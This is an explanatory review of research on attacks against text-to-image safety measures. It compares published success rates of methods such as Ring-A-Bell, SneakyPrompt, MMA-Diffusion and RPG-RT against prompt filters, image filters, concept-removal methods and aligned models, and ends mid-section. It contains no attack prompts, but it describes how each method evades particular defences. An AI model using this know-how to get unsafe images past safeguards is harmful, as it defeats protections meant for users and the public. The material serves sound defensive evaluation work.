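# Why attacks on text-to-image safety measures transfer unevenly between defences and commercial services

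## How image generators are protected and how attacks on them are measured

A text-to-image model is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Anyone can download some of these models, such as Stable Diffusion. Others, such as OpenAI's DALL-E and Midjourney, are hosted services, which users can reach only through the operator's website or programming interface, without seeing how they are protected. Because these models can produce sexual, violent or hateful pictures, developers add safety measures. Researchers test those measures by attacking them, which means searching for prompts that make a protected system produce an unsafe picture. An attack that defeats one defence most of the time may almost never defeat another, and success on one commercial service does not reliably predict success on another.

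An early test case was the undocumented filter released with Stable Diffusion in August 2022. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out how it operates from the public code. The filter feeds each finished image to CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps pictures and texts to vectors in a shared space, so that a picture lands near its caption. It then computes the cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point the same way) between the image's vector and 17 stored vectors, each representing a forbidden concept. If any similarity exceeds the threshold for that concept, the user gets a black image. The developers had published the 17 vectors but not the words they encoded. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of these exactly and found near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concerned sex or nudity rather than violence or gore, and violent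 images passed the filter.

The developers hid the words to spare users explicit content. Rando and colleagues accepted that reason but thought it didn't justify the secrecy, since people building applications on the model couldn't easily notice the gap and add their own check. Later researchers could still measure the gap. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), a study of image models corrupted through poisoned training feedback, tested Stable Diffusion's filter and Q16, a separate detector of inappropriate images, on 256 pictures from such models. Of the 159 pictures that contained blood, Stable Diffusion's filter flagged 8 and Q16 flagged 149, though Q16 also flagged 43 pictures without blood.

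The 2022 filter let some prompts through even for sexual content, and those prompts provide an early case of uneven transfer. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a system other than the one it was developed on. *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023) found that the 2022 study's prompts passed Stable Diffusion's filter 23.51% of the time, but none got through on DALL-E 2. OpenAI did not make DALL-E 2's defences public, so the two figures alone don't explain the difference.

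### From a prompt to an image

Most published attacks and defences concern Stable Diffusion. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divides the model into three parts: a text encoder (part of CLIP), which turns the prompt into vectors; a denoising network, which uses those vectors to guide how it forms the picture; and an image autoencoder, whose decoder converts the result into pixels. The denoising network works on a compressed version of the image, called the latent, rather than on its pixels. This design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The compression drops detail the eye would hardly notice and greatly reduces the computing needed.

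In training, the program adds random noise to the latent of a real image, and the network learns to predict that noise from the noisy latent, the step number and the caption. Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current latent, and the program removes some of it before the next step. The network uses the prompt's vectors at every step through cross-attention, a mechanism that lets each part of the picture draw on the words most relevant to it. Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt gives a different picture on each run, so an attack can succeed on one run and fail on another.

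Classifier-free guidance controls how strongly the prompt steers all this. At each step the network makes two noise estimates, one with the prompt's vectors $c$ and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$. The difference between them is the direction in which the prompt pulls, and a guidance scale $\alpha$ multiplies it:

$$\tilde\epsilon(z_t,c,t)=\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing,t)+\alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing,t)]$$

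Here $z_t$ is the latent at step $t$. At $\alpha=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $\alpha=1$ the result is the network's ordinary estimate for the prompt, and above 1 the result goes past that estimate. *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) used $\alpha=7.5$ by default when attacking Stable Diffusion 3. If the estimate for one number in the latent is 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it, the guided estimate at that setting is 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95.

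Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced the technique in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. They write the right-hand side as $(1+w)$ times the estimate with the prompt minus $w$ times the estimate without it, which is the same formula with $\alpha=1+w$. One network supplies both estimates because they randomly blanked out the condition during training. Stronger guidance improves individual images but reduces variety. Models other than Stable Diffusion also use the technique; *Generative Models* (2026) lists OpenAI's GLIDE and DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen. Some safety defences change the guidance while the image is forming, to steer it away from an unwanted concept.

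### One request through a protected system

When a user asks a fully protected system for a gory scene, the prompt filter acts first. It checks the text and can refuse the request before the image generator runs, so a refusal uses little compute. Some prompt filters match words against a blocklist, while others use a trained classifier or a language model. *Mirage* (2026) also includes filters that measure perplexity, a score for how improbable a string of text is, as a sign of machine-made attack prompts. The way each kind of filter processes text matters a good deal for whether attacks transfer.

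If the prompt passes, it reaches the generator, which may have its own defence. In an aligned model, the developer has filtered unsafe pictures out of the training data or trained the model to favour safe ones. A removal method changes the weights or the generation process and is meant to stop the model drawing a chosen concept. With either defence, the user still gets a picture rather than a refusal, and if the defence works, the picture leaves out the unsafe content, such as gore.

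The image filter comes last and checks the finished picture before the user sees it. *Mirage* distinguishes three types. Some filters, including Stable Diffusion's, use CLIP to compare the picture with stored concepts. Others are classifiers that label the whole picture safe or unsafe, or detectors such as NudeNet that look for exposed body parts in particular regions. Any of these can catch a picture whose prompt looked innocent.

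Papers classify these defences differently. Yang and colleagues put Stable Diffusion's filter in a separate class, "text-image-based", because its stored vectors come from text, although it would count as an image filter if classified by where it acts. The distinction between removal methods and aligned models is even less clear. Cao and colleagues count SafetyDPO, which trains a model to prefer safe images, as safety alignment in their experiments but as concept removal in their review of earlier work.

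Li, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, write a protected system as a function that returns either a picture or a refusal, $\bot$. With the random starting noise $s$ written out, which they leave implicit, it reads:

$$T(x,s)=\begin{cases}\bot & \text{if } F(x)=1\\ \bot & \text{if } F(x)=0 \text{ and } H(G(x,s))=1\\ G(x,s) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

$F$ is the prompt filter, $G$ is the generator and $H$ is the image filter, and a value of 1 means rejection. A removal method or safety training replaces $G$ with a safer generator without adding a line to the function. Combined defences use two or more of these types of protection in one system, such as a prompt filter in front of a generator altered by a removal method.

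An attempt to get an unsafe picture succeeds only if $F$ lets the prompt in, $G$ draws the unsafe content, and $H$ lets the picture out. It can fail with a refusal or with a harmless picture. A bypass rate counts only refusals as failures, so it can greatly overstate an attack's success. Li and colleagues tested an attack named DACA on Stable Diffusion 3.5 behind ShieldGemma, a prompt filter that runs on a language model. DACA's prompts passed the filter 59.33% of the time. With one image per prompt, an automated detector judged only 10.67% of the attempts to have produced an unsafe picture, and a second detector judged 12.00% to have done so.

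In such a test, the researchers use their own detector, which is separate from the system under attack. If the system has an image filter, an attack counts as a success only when the filter accepts a picture that the detector rejects. The success rate would therefore always be zero if the filter and the detector were the same program.

### What the attacker can see

A white-box attack uses the target model's weights or gradients (measures of how a small change in the input would change the output). This requires a copy of the model, which no hosted service provides. A black-box attack uses at most the pictures and refusals that the target returns.

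Some black-box attacks, called query-based attacks, send the target trial prompts and use its responses to choose the next ones. This lets attackers learn about defences they cannot inspect, but operators often charge by the query and can watch for suspicious traffic. Cao and colleagues report that SneakyPrompt, Yang and colleagues' attack, needed 50 queries for each new prompt, and that FLIRT, another query-based attack, needed 1,000. In a zero-query attack, such as the one *Mind the Gap* describes, attackers prepare the prompt on their own stand-in models and send the target nothing until it is finished. They avoid the charges and scrutiny that trial queries can bring, but they must guess at the target's defences.

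These labels describe a pairing of attack and target more than an attack alone. MMA-Diffusion, for instance, uses gradients, so it is a white-box attack against an open model. Li and colleagues also tried it on GPT-image-2, an OpenAI service whose gradients outsiders do not have. They could only submit prompts already generated using another model, so this was a transfer attack, regardless of how much the attack's makers knew about that other model.

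Some attacks fall between white-box and black-box. Stable Diffusion uses a public CLIP text encoder, as Yang and colleagues point out, while the encoder in DALL-E 2 is closed. An attacker who never inspects Stable Diffusion's denoising network can still have an exact copy of the component that processes the prompt. The labels for this kind of access are unsettled. Cao and colleagues describe Ring-A-Bell, an attack that relies on a CLIP text encoder, as grey-box in their introduction but list it with the black-box attacks in their results. The attacker in a "black-box" attack may therefore know a good deal about Stable Diffusion and very little about a commercial service.

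### Three meanings of transfer

In its narrowest sense, transfer means submitting a finished prompt unchanged to another system, as when the 2022 prompts were tested on DALL-E 2. The baseline for such a test is the prompt's success rate on its original system, which can be below 100%. Yang and colleagues therefore separate one-time use, in which the attacker searches for a fresh prompt each time, from re-use of a prompt that worked before, and they warn that randomness in generation may lower the success of re-used prompts. If a prompt works half the time on its original system and a quarter of the time on a new one, the new system has stopped half of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, not three quarters.

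A researcher can also re-run the whole method against the new system, searching for new prompts with whatever access the method requires. High success here means that the method is general, but it does not show that any particular prompt would work on both systems. Sometimes the method cannot run at all. Cao and colleagues report no figures for P4D, a white-box attack, on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3, because P4D has to match the target against an undefended model and the newer versions do not allow it. Re-running a method is also weaker than an adaptive attack, in which the attacker adjusts the method to the defence under test. Without that adjustment, the new search may fail again because it has the wrong objective.

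The remaining sense of transfer applies to attacks that train a model to write the prompts. Cao and colleagues' system, RPG-RT, fine-tunes a language model on one target's responses, and the trained model can then attack a different target without further training. In one comparison, they trained an attacker against Safe Latent Diffusion, a removal method, in its second-strongest setting. It succeeded on 76.95% of images against that target, 76.53% against Stable Diffusion 2, an aligned model, and 4.00% against Stable Diffusion's built-in image filter. A single "transfer rate" for this attacker would mean little because its success differed so much between the two new targets.

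Cao and colleagues also use the word for applying a trained attacker to new prompts on the system it was trained on. Against the built-in filter, RPG-RT scored 43.16% on its original prompts and 37.94% on 94 unseen ones. The unseen prompts required no new queries, since all 9,000 were made during training. This is a fair test of whether the attacker learned something general about the filter, but it doesn't measure whether the attack works against a second defence.

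### Counting successes

Attack success rate is the share of attempts that pass every defence and yield an image judged unsafe. Everything depends on what counts as an attempt. Let a test use $n$ prompts with $N$ images requested for each, and let $s_{ij}$ equal 1 if image $j$ from prompt $i$ is a success and 0 if it is not. The rate per image is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{image}}=\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{N}s_{ij}$$

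and the share of prompts with at least one success in $N$ attempts is

$$\text{ASR}_{N}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j\le N}s_{ij}$$

Cao and colleagues report the success rate per image, generating 30 images for each prompt without fixing the random seed. Their main set of 95 prompts gives 2,850 attempts on each system. Li and colleagues report how often an attack succeeds with a single image, where the two definitions give the same rate, and how often it succeeds at least once in four images.

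The success rate per image can differ widely from the share of prompts that succeed at least once in ten attempts. In an invented example, systems A and B each generate ten images for each of ten prompts. On system A, every prompt yields exactly one unsafe image. On system B, one prompt yields ten unsafe images and the other nine yield none. Both systems produce 10 unsafe images out of 100, so the rate per image is 10% for each. The share of prompts with at least one unsafe image is 100% for system A and 10% for system B.

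Both figures are correct. The two systems are equally risky if someone picks one of the prompts at random and tries it once. If they can keep requesting images, any of the ten prompts will eventually work on A, but only one of them will ever work on B. However, anyone who learns which prompt works on B needs only one attempt, and no prompt on A is that reliable.

The number of attempts matters as much as the rule. If every image from a prompt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $N$ images is $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p=5\%$, this is about 19% with four images and about 79% with thirty. But the formula can't convert one published rate into the other, because the chance of success differs between prompts, as on system B. That conversion requires the results for each prompt.

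Measuring attacks also requires a rule for counting withheld images. In a test on 256 pictures, the Q16 detector let 64 through, 10 of which contained blood. That is 15.63% of the accepted pictures and 3.91% of all 256. *The Alignment Illusion* reports both figures. Attack success rate is the share of all attempts that succeed, so refused attempts count in the denominator.

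## The same attacks tested on nineteen protected systems

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the prompts, the detector and the counting rule usually differ. Cao and colleagues kept all three the same while running seven attacks on nineteen protected systems. One attack, RPG-RT, is their own, so its scores warrant more caution than the rest. But even without RPG-RT, success rates vary enormously from one defence to the next, and the authors had no obvious stake in which defence stopped which of the other six attacks.

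### The prompts, the defences and the attacks

Cao and colleagues took the 95 prompts from I2P, an established dataset of prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, choosing the ones rated above 50% for nudity. Each prompt had 30 images, and an image counted as a success if the NudeNet detector found any of five kinds of exposed body part in it. The rates below are shares of images unless noted.

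Six of the nineteen systems add a single filter to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Three are prompt filters: a word list, a text classifier, and GuardT2I, which its developers designed to catch attack prompts. The other three are image filters: an ordinary image classifier, a classifier that works on CLIP vectors, and Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, which the study calls the text-image filter. Eight other systems use removal methods, including Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) at its two highest strengths, "strong" and "max", and ESD, which fine-tunes the model to erase a concept. Three more are aligned models: Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion 3 and a model trained with SafetyDPO. The last two combine defences, and the stricter one cut RPG-RT's success to 13.89%.

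The attacks need different access and pursue different objectives:

- MMA-Diffusion, a white-box attack, looks for text that keeps the unsafe meaning of a request but passes the safety checks.
- P4D, a white-box attack in two variants (P4D-K and P4D-N), tries to make the protected model's noise estimates match those of an unprotected model.
- SneakyPrompt, a black-box attack that queries the target, looks for a prompt that the filters accept and that still produces the picture originally asked for.
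- Ring-A-Bell needs only a CLIP text encoder, and its aim is to strengthen the unsafe content of the prompt.
- FLIRT, a black-box attack, ranks the target's responses and uses them to steer a language model towards prompts that give unsafe pictures.
- RPG-RT, also black-box, trains its language model to write prompts that give pictures both unsafe and close to the original scene.

RPG-RT assumes nothing about how the target protects itself. It ranks an unsafe picture above a refusal or a harmless picture. But it doesn't rank a harmless picture above a refusal, because a refusal suggests that the request still carried unsafe content, which is half of what the attacker wants. To compare two pictures of the same kind, it uses a score

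$$\text{score}=h+c\,s$$

where $h$ is how harmful the picture is, $s$ is how closely its innocent content resembles what an undefended model draws from the original prompt, and $c$ sets how much resemblance counts. Cao and colleagues trained a separate model to produce $h$ and $s$, because plain CLIP similarity mixes them up: two pictures can score as similar because both show the same room or because both show nudity.

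### Success rates by defence

The table covers ten of the nineteen systems and gives the percentage of images that succeeded on each. Dashes mark the two newer versions of Stable Diffusion, on which P4D cannot run.

| Defence | MMA-Diffusion | P4D-K | P4D-N | SneakyPrompt | Ring-A-Bell | FLIRT | RPG-RT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list (prompt filter) | 19.86 | 28.28 | 11.86 | 29.30 | 0.74 | 34.56 | 80.98 |
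| Text classifier (prompt filter) | 6.84 | 24.56 | 9.02 | 43.12 | 1.02 | 30.00 | 63.19 |
| Image classifier (image filter) | 54.98 | 64.88 | 57.75 | 50.21 | 79.54 | 49.82 | 86.32 |
| Text-image filter (image filter) | 14.91 | 14.39 | 14.00 | 14.39 | 3.01 | 14.91 | 43.16 |
| SLD-strong (removal) | 24.49 | 29.93 | 31.37 | 20.60 | 72.46 | 41.93 | 76.95 |
| SLD-max (removal) | 15.72 | 18.07 | 23.93 | 12.53 | 44.88 | 26.14 | 41.15 |
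| ESD (removal) | 11.16 | 29.12 | 32.14 | 8.46 | 31.05 | 13.86 | 62.91 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (aligned) | 39.02 | – | – | 33.30 | 73.72 | 51.93 | 97.85 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 (aligned) | 17.96 | – | – | 17.96 | 60.04 | 36.14 | 97.26 |
| SafetyDPO (aligned) | 22.06 | 7.40 | 40.70 | 19.58 | 72.39 | 31.40 | 80.25 |

Ring-A-Bell's results vary the most. It scores 0.74% against the word list, 72.46% against SLD-strong and 60.04% on Stable Diffusion 3. These figures very probably come from the same set of prompts, because Cao and colleagues report an identical average prompt perplexity of 7306.63 for Ring-A-Bell on fourteen of the nineteen systems, including these three. So this is transfer in the narrowest sense, with the same prompts used against different defences (and in one case a different model).

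Ring-A-Bell's 0.74% success rate against the word-list system is about 21 of 2,850 images, and all 21 must have come from a single prompt. Cao and colleagues report that only 1.05% of its prompts, or one in 95, ever succeeded against that system in 30 tries. A word list always gives the same result for the same text, so it blocked the other 94 prompts on every try. The text-image filter checks each new image separately. Ring-A-Bell's success rate there was also low, at 3.01%, but the successes were spread across 39.36% of its prompts.

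Ring-A-Bell's results don't quite fit a pattern of beating removal methods and losing to filters. Its best result, 79.54%, was against a filter, the image classifier, and it scored 43.51% against the filter that works on CLIP vectors. It failed against all three prompt filters and one of the three image filters. It also didn't do especially well against every removal method, since its 31.05% on ESD is slightly below P4D-N's 32.14%. The image classifier may be weak, given that every attack got at least 49% of its images past it. Cao and colleagues don't report how often the unmodified prompts succeed on each system, so we can't tell from their table whether a high score reflects a weak filter or a strong attack.

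Replacing the word list with the text classifier would make the system safer against MMA-Diffusion but less safe against SneakyPrompt. MMA-Diffusion falls from 19.86% against the word list to 6.84% against the classifier, while SneakyPrompt rises from 29.30% to 43.12%.

Neither greater access to the protected model nor the attack's objective explains which attacks score highest. P4D uses the protected model's weights, yet its better variant scored only 31.37% against SLD-strong, less than half the score of Ring-A-Bell, which used a text encoder and no knowledge of SLD. The two P4D variants have the same objective and access, but P4D-N scored 40.70% against SafetyDPO while P4D-K scored 7.40%. Against SafeGen, another removal method, the order reversed, with 3.65% for P4D-N and 24.74% for P4D-K.

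The two SLD rows isolate the effect of strength, because they show the same defence at two settings. Moving from strong to max lowered every attack's success rate by a relative 24% to 47%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same, except that Ring-A-Bell overtook RPG-RT at the top. Changing the type of defence reorders the attacks much more. Between SLD-strong and the word list, SneakyPrompt rises from last of the seven to third, while Ring-A-Bell falls from second to last. If defences differed only in strength, the success rates should fall together, as they do between the two SLD settings, and the ranking should hold.

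### How much RPG-RT's lead is worth

RPG-RT has the highest success rate on every system except SLD-max, where Ring-A-Bell leads by 44.88% to 41.15%. Its lead on the other eighteen is often very large. Against AdvUnlearn, a removal method, RPG-RT succeeds 40.35% of the time, while each of the other attacks succeeds less than 2% of the time. However, RPG-RT's developers chose the competing attacks, ran them and scored the results.

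The RPG-RT study ran the other attacks with their published settings. This is reasonable, but it means that only RPG-RT adapted to a target through repeated rounds of training. Ring-A-Bell, at the other extreme, learned nothing from the target. The number of queries alone doesn't explain RPG-RT's lead, since in the study's own comparison FLIRT used 30,000 queries and 33.4 hours, while RPG-RT used 9,000 queries and about 24 hours. FLIRT also works on groups of five prompts rather than single ones, so its figures are a little less comparable with the rest.

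A more serious worry is that RPG-RT seems to have learned from the same detector that later scored it. It needs a detector during training to identify unsafe pictures, and NudeNet is the only nudity detector the paper names. Some of RPG-RT's advantage could come from learning what NudeNet flags, which is not quite the same as what a person would call unsafe.

Testing RPG-RT on the prompts it trained with also inflates its scores somewhat. On the 94 unseen prompts, which have milder nudity ratings, its lead over Ring-A-Bell nearly disappeared against SLD-strong (69.50% to 69.15%) but remained large on Stable Diffusion 3 (96.77% to 57.27%). The competing attacks were optimised afresh on these prompts, while RPG-RT had no further training, so the comparison, if anything, favours the competitors.

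RPG-RT's success rate also depends on how closely the attacker wants the image to resemble the original scene. Against the text-image filter, it scored 43.16% at its default setting. When Cao and colleagues gave resemblance less weight, the rate rose as high as 77.72%, and when they gave it more, the rate fell to 23.05%. The filter was the same in each test, so the 43.16% depends on the attacker's setting as well as the filter. Even the lowest of these rates is well above the 14.91% that the best competing attack reached, so RPG-RT's lead on this filter looks real.

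### Moving a trained attacker between systems

Cao and colleagues trained a separate RPG-RT attacker against each of three systems, then ran each attacker on all three without further training. In the table below, each row is the system an attacker trained against, each column is the system it attacked, and each cell gives the percentage of images that succeeded.

| Trained against | Text-image filter | Stable Diffusion 2 | SLD-strong |
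|---|---|---|---|
| Text-image filter | 43.16 | 51.54 | 23.82 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 6.46 | 97.26 | 55.33 |
| SLD-strong | 4.00 | 76.53 | 76.95 |

The study labels the middle system Stable Diffusion 2, but its main results list the 97.26% score under Stable Diffusion 3 and give 97.85% for version 2.1. One of the labels may be wrong. Both versions are aligned models, so the comparison between types of defence holds either way.

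The attacker trained against SLD-strong does about as well on the aligned model as on SLD-strong, but almost completely fails against the filter. The attacker trained against the filter transfers better. It scores 23.82% on SLD-strong and 51.54% on the aligned model, and the latter is higher than its score on the filter.

Some of this gap comes from the targets themselves, since the filter is hard even for the attacker that trained on it. One way to allow for that is to divide each result by the success of the attacker that trained on the same target:

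$$r_{A\to B}=\frac{\text{ASR}(\text{trained on }A,\ \text{attacking }B)}{\text{ASR}(\text{trained on }B,\ \text{attacking }B)}$$

From SLD-strong to the filter, this gives 4.00 / 43.16, or about 9%. From the filter to SLD-strong, it gives 23.82 / 76.95, or about 31%. The aligned model behaves much as SLD-strong does. Moving from it to the filter preserves 15%, and the reverse preserves 53%. Moving between SLD-strong and the aligned model preserves 79% in one direction and 72% in the other. The asymmetry is smaller than in the raw percentages, but it remains.

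Uneven transfer can't be explained by differences in strength alone, or by each type of defence requiring prompts that work on no other type. If only strength mattered, an attacker trained on the filter, the hardest of the three defences to beat, should do well on the other two. But it scores 23.82% on SLD-strong, while an attacker trained on the aligned model scores 55.33%. Some of what the filter-trained attacker learned does carry over, since about half of its images on the aligned model succeed.

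Cao and colleagues suggest that filters often reject strongly unsafe content. That fits the results for the attacker trained against SLD-strong, which gets 4.00% past the filter, and for Ring-A-Bell, which strengthens the unsafe content and gets 3.01% past the same filter. It is less clear why prompts that satisfy the filter still draw nudity from models meant to avoid it. The close match between SLD-strong and the aligned model also needs explaining, because SLD steers the model during image generation, while alignment takes place during training.

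The test covers only one system of each type, and its only filter is an image filter, so it does not show how attackers would transfer to or from a prompt filter. Cao and colleagues do not report how much results vary across repeated training runs. The difference between 76.53% and 76.95% is therefore too small to interpret, but the gap between 4.00% and 23.82% is large enough to take seriously.

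### A second comparison, for filters only

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a partial check from another group in *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, a benchmark of 6,432 prompts in 14 subcategories, from explicit pornography and bloody scenes to company logos. For the attack test, they drew 50 prompts from each subcategory, 700 in all, and ran five attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4 behind several filters. They made two images per prompt and counted the prompt as a success if at least one was risky. A vision-language model judged the images using a description of the risky elements to look for in each case, and was right 91.8% of the time in their own checks.

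MMA-Diffusion and SneakyPrompt appear in both studies. The other three attacks, DACA, PGJ and MJA, use language models to reword a request so that it passes a filter but still produces an unsafe picture. Some of this study's researchers also worked on MJA, so they too are partly evaluating their own work. The table shows the percentage of prompts that succeeded, averaged over the 14 subcategories.

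| Attack | Word list | Text classifier | Image classifier | Q16 (image filter) | All four filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 19 | 67 | 47 | 0 |
| MMA-Diffusion | 64 | 23 | 76 | 58 | 5 |
| SneakyPrompt | 17 | 40 | 71 | 53 | 9 |
| DACA | 10 | 27 | 75 | 56 | 3 |
| PGJ | 22 | 27 | 75 | 57 | 5 |
| MJA | 41 | 52 | 79 | 54 | 25 |

As in the earlier study, which used the same public text classifier, MMA-Diffusion does worse against the classifier than against the word list, and SneakyPrompt does better. MMA-Diffusion's success rate falls from 64% to 23%, while SneakyPrompt's rises from 17% to 40%. The pattern holds separately for explicit pornography, suggestive images, weapons and blood, so it isn't limited to nudity. Zhang and colleagues attribute the fall to MMA-Diffusion avoiding the listed words but keeping the unsafe meaning in the text's numerical features, which the classifier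 uses to detect it.

The studies disagree about which attack works better against a word list. Cao and colleagues found SneakyPrompt ahead of MMA-Diffusion, 29.30% to 19.86%. For explicit pornography, the subcategory closest to Cao's nudity test, Zhang and colleagues found MMA-Diffusion ahead, 90% to 10%. Different rules for counting successes can't fully explain the disagreement, because SneakyPrompt still leads in Cao's study when one success in 30 images is enough. The lists are a likelier cause. Cao and colleagues used a public list of obscene words, while Zhang and colleagues built theirs from the most common risky words in their own prompts. An attack prompt could easily avoid one list but contain words on the other, so knowing that a defence uses a word list is apparently not enough to predict which of the two attacks will do better.

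The most useful addition in this benchmark is the set of results without any attack. The image classifier let 67% of prompts succeed without an attack, and the best attack raised that only to 79%. This classifier looks for sexual content and mostly ignores the rest. Without an attack, 14% of explicit prompts succeeded against it, compared with 84% of prompts for weapons and conflict. MMA-Diffusion added 62 percentage points against the word list and 9 against the image classifier, so by this measure the word list was far more vulnerable to it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that image filters are more susceptible to attack than prompt filters because every attack scores higher against them, but those scores include prompts that succeed without an attack.

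When all four filters ran together, MJA reached 25% and no other attack got above 9%. MMA-Diffusion beat MJA against the word list and Q16 individually, but it dropped from 64% against one filter to 5% against all four. At least for MMA-Diffusion, doing well against one filter was evidently a poor guide to doing well against several.

Zhang and colleagues didn't run these attacks on removal methods or aligned models, and they didn't include Ring-A-Bell or RPG-RT, so their results can't be used to check Ring-A-Bell's reversal or the asymmetry between trained attackers. They did test removal methods on ordinary prompts, using selected subcategories from the full benchmark and the same rule of one success in two images. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced a risky picture for 97.6% of explicit prompts without protection and for 87.4% with SLD. For violence, SLD cut the figure from 74.2% to 17.9%. A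 removal method called TRCE did much better on explicit prompts, only 3.2% of which succeeded.

Aligned models can also produce risky images at high rates without an attack. Stable Diffusion 3 did so for 83.4% of the explicit prompts, although Zhang and colleagues had discarded prompts that failed on that model and on another, FLUX, which inflates the figure. In the nudity test, SneakyPrompt and MMA-Diffusion each had a 17.96% success rate on Stable Diffusion 3, but that test used different starting prompts and counted images rather than prompts, so the rates can't be directly compared. Still, a low success rate for an elaborate attack doesn't establish that the model would resist a plain request.

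## First explanation: filters and removal methods reward different prompts

Ring-A-Bell strengthens the unsafe content of a prompt, and Cao and colleagues connect this to both its success against removal methods and its failure against filters. A prompt that evokes a removed concept more strongly is more likely to bring it back, but is also easier for a filter to recognise. An attack aimed at filters has to make the concept hard to recognise, but then the generator may not draw it. If this is right, attacks transfer badly between the two kinds of defence because changes that make a prompt work better against one often make it work worse against the other.

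### How filters reach a decision

A word-list filter blocks any prompt that contains a listed term. It misses any unsafe request that avoids those terms, because it ignores the prompt's meaning.

*Erased but Exploitable* (2026) found that a gibberish detector flagged 100% of Ring-A-Bell's prompts, so filters might be rejecting them for being odd rather than for evoking nudity. A text classifier could have rejected them for either reason. But the prompts stopped by the word list must have contained forbidden words, because the list checks for nothing else. Odd text also can't explain the attack's poor result against Stable Diffusion's built-in filter, which checks only the picture.

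A text classifier estimates how likely the whole prompt is to be unsafe. *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models* (2025) describes one that is a small language model trained on labelled Reddit data. Such a classifier can recognise unsafe wording that isn't on any list, but it is trained on ordinary text, which contains no information about what a particular generator will draw.

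In *AEIOU*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that a public text classifier flagged 98.06% of Ring-A-Bell's prompts but only 58.41% of the more harmful prompts in I2P, which real users wrote. It also flagged 35.34% of harmless photo captions, so it caught some of the attack prompts only because it flagged so much text. OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 0.10% of the harmless captions, but it caught just 6.00% of the more harmful I2P prompts. Wang and colleagues suggest that general-purpose tools perform poorly on I2P because they have to handle text from many applications.

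A language-model filter, such as ShieldGemma, assesses the meaning of the whole prompt. It can catch an unsafe request in unfamiliar words, but it doesn't assess the image that the generator will make. Passing this kind of filter doesn't guarantee passing a simpler one. In *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, one set of prompts passed a language-model filter and a word list 99.0% of the time each, but passed a text classifier only 31.0% of the time. The attack had used the same language-model filter while constructing its prompts.

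Li and colleagues saw a similar split when they limited their attack to one stand-in filter. When the stand-in was a classifier, the attack did well against a classifier and badly against ShieldGemma, and when it was a language-model filter, the results were reversed. Whether a prompt is hard to recognise therefore depends on the filter, so the explanation must distinguish between filters.

Stable Diffusion's built-in filter compares pictures with stored concepts, but a similarity filter can also check prompts, as *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) describes. A reworded prompt that scores just below the threshold passes even if its meaning has hardly changed, and lowering the threshold to catch it also blocks more harmless prompts. When the filter checks the picture, rewording helps an attacker only if it changes the generated picture. Both versions can miss any concept that their developers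 didn't store.

### GuardT2I and the cost of concealment

*GuardT2I* (Yang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) works from the same encoding of the prompt that the generator uses, because a prompt can look harmless or meaningless to a person while its encoding still carries an unsafe meaning. Its language model, trained on 10 million image captions, translates encodings back into plain text. The translation of an ordinary prompt roughly repeats the original, but the translation of an attack prompt may make the hidden unsafe meaning explicit.

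GuardT2I then checks whether the translation contains any of 25 forbidden words and measures how closely it resembles the prompt. The resemblance check accounts for most of GuardT2I's ability to tell attack prompts from harmless ones. The developers measured this ability as the chance of ranking a random attack prompt as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50%. Averaged over four sets of prompts, the word check alone scored 59.65%, the resemblance check 94.60%, and the two together 95.58%.

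These checks miss a prompt that openly asks for something the developers forgot to list, because the translation matches the prompt and contains no forbidden word. Yang, Gao and colleagues report such a failure with a fake news picture of Donald Trump and suggest adding his name to the list. GuardT2I can also raise false alarms over rare terms, because the translator may not reproduce them.

Some attacks designed for removal methods are hard for the GuardT2I filter to catch. To stop 95% of Ring-A-Bell's prompts, GuardT2I had to refuse only 0.35% of harmless ones, but stopping 95% of P4D's meant refusing 41.67%. P4D also targets protected generators, but it doesn't try to strengthen the removed concept in the prompt. The conflict between beating removal methods and evading filters may therefore be much sharper for Ring-A-Bell than for removal attacks in general.

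The developers also attacked GuardT2I with full knowledge of how it works. They modified MMA-Diffusion to seek prompts that would both pass GuardT2I and produce an unsafe picture, and varied the weight on each goal. With the least weight on passing, 33% of 100 prompts got through, and 36% of those produced an unsafe picture, for an overall success rate of 12%. With the most weight on passing, 71% got through, but only 12.67% of those produced an unsafe picture, or 9% overall. The highest overall success rate, 16%, came from a setting in between.

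This is unusually direct evidence for the conflict, because only the balance between the two goals changed, but it doesn't show that the conflict is unavoidable. A search with limited time will usually do worse at one goal when the other is given more weight, even if some prompts would satisfy both. When GuardT2I's developers doubled the length of the search, the best success rate rose to 24%, so part of the difficulty was finding suitable prompts. In Cao and colleagues' nudity test, FLIRT and RPG-RT got 25.69% and 32.49% of their images past GuardT2I without using information about how it worked. Those figures come from different prompts and a different judge, but they suggest that the developers' search hadn't reached the highest possible success rate.

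### The filter-generator discrepancy

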